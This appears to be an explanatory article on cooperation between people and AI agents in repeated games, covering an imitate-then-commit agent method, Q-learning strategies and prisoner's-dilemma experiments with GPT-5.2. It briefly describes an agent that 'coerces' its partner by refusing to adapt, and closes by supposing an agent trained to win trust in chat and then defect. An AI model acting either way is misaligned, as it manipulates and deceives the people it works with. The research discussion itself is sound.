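Suppose an agent in the role of the experienced surgeon imitates one for ten operations. In eight of them, the agent and its inexperienced partner both work cautiously, and in the other two both take the balanced approach. The partner earns an average of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 points. The agent then picks the cautious approach with probability 0.8 or the balanced one with probability 0.2, and uses it in all later operations. Her best response to the cautious approach is to work cautiously too, which earns her 7 points, and her best response to the balanced approach earns her 6. Her expected reward is still 6.8, and the agent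 never had to learn her reward table. In general, her best response earns at least as much on average as she earned during the imitation phase, because she could always keep doing what she did then.

The number of past relationships the agent must observe grows roughly as N^(2(L + 1)), where N is the number of actions and L is the number of rounds it spends imitating. With three actions, this factor is about 530,000 for five rounds of imitation and about 10⁹⁶ for 100 rounds. Each extra round multiplies it by nine, so the method is practical only if people settle into a good arrangement quickly, as the guarantee assumes.

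It also assumes that people will adapt to an agent that has stopped adapting to them, when they might switch it off instead. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that the agent tries to "coerce" its partner into a good outcome (the quotation marks are theirs).

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same model to office assistants. In its example, a team leader named Alice teaches an assistant to be considerate toward her colleagues, but it stays curt under pressure and hands out work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints. The assistant has learned from conversations between people, where colleagues rarely go silent like this, so it hasn't learned to ask about them. Çelikok and colleagues take their theorem to suggest that imitating human conversations may be the wrong training objective for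 long relationships. Neither paper tests the method with people.

### Human pairs and machine pairs

An agent trained against copies of itself might be ready for a human partner if people and algorithms played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates how much each action will earn in the long run, given what happened in recent rounds, and updates the estimate after every round. The pairs played twelve versions of the game, which combined three different rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors.

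With standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. In the versions least favorable to cooperation, people sometimes cooperated, but the algorithms never did. The result depends partly on how the algorithms explore. When Kasberger and colleagues made them try random actions more often, the algorithms cooperated more than people in games where both the discount factor and the reward for cooperating were very high.

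Among pairs that cooperated, people and algorithms also used different strategies. People mostly used tit-for-tat or Grim. The algorithms used tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and a previously undocumented policy that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players who follow this policy alternate between cooperating and defecting together. In the café game they would average 2 points, halfway between the scores for lasting cooperation and lasting conflict. The algorithms learned these strategies while training with one fixed partner. When they changed partners within larger groups, the new policy disappeared and Grim became common.

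A person who plays tit-for-tat could easily misread an agent with one of these other policies. But the experiment had no mixed pairs, so it can't show what would happen if the two played each other.

### Do people cooperate with a partner they know is a machine?

Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with an AI agent than with another person, which researchers call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos explain that it is clearest in games that people play only once and without talking. In such games, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. So the penalty doesn't have to come from distrust. It may also vary between cultures, since people in Japan have treated artificial and human partners alike in games where people in the United States did not.

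Conversation seems to reduce the penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants and language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. It found that such agents can overcome the penalty in social dilemmas if the players can communicate.

Anwar and Georgalos tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 people and the language model GPT-5.2. Each person played seven matches. After each round, the match had a 0.8 probability of continuing, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector earned 37 and a lone cooperator nothing. With these rewards, the first threshold is 0.35 and the second is 0.65. Both are below 0.8, so the game favored cooperation. The instructions told people whether their partner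 was an AI or another participant.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each match | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before each round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before each round | about 77% | 69% |

A single conversation before the match produced nearly all the benefit of talking before every round. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people, talking before every round had raised cooperation further. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that more talk could add little with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected first and, in every condition, cooperated in the first round of about 90% of matches or more.

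Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of matches, and the person defected first in nearly all of these. Defecting usually didn't pay, because the AI mostly played tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates earns an average of 30/0.2 = 150 points per match, while one who always defects earns 37 + 17 × 0.8/0.2 = 105. At 8 pence per point, always defecting earns £3.60 less in a match that counts for payment.

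With chat, the experiment found no machine penalty. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, but the difference was only borderline significant and was no longer statistically detectable in the last three matches. Mutual cooperation was 14 points higher with the AI, but that figure also depends on how often the partner cooperated, and the AI cooperated very often. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether there would be a penalty when players can't talk.

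Some of these comparisons are less certain because the sessions took place in different cities. Both conditions in which people chatted with the AI ran in Lancaster, while the silent condition and the human pairs ran in Birmingham. The effect of chat is probably too large to be explained by differences between two groups of British students, but such differences could explain the 8-point gap between human and AI partners. People also had two minutes per round to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds to chat with each other, because the model replied more slowly.

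People seem to have followed different policies with human and AI partners. When they could talk before every round, the most common policy with a human was tit-for-tat, which an estimated 40 percent followed. With the AI, it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 percent, compared with 15 percent with a human. But these policies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16 percent of rounds with the AI came after a defection, so the estimates are uncertain. The difference in unconditional cooperation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

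People kept their promises to cooperate more than 90% of the time, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Failing to punish did them little harm with GPT-5.2, which rarely gave them a reason to do it. The experiment did not include an agent that a company had trained to win trust in the chat and then defect. Such an agent would have more to gain from people who often don't carry out their threats.
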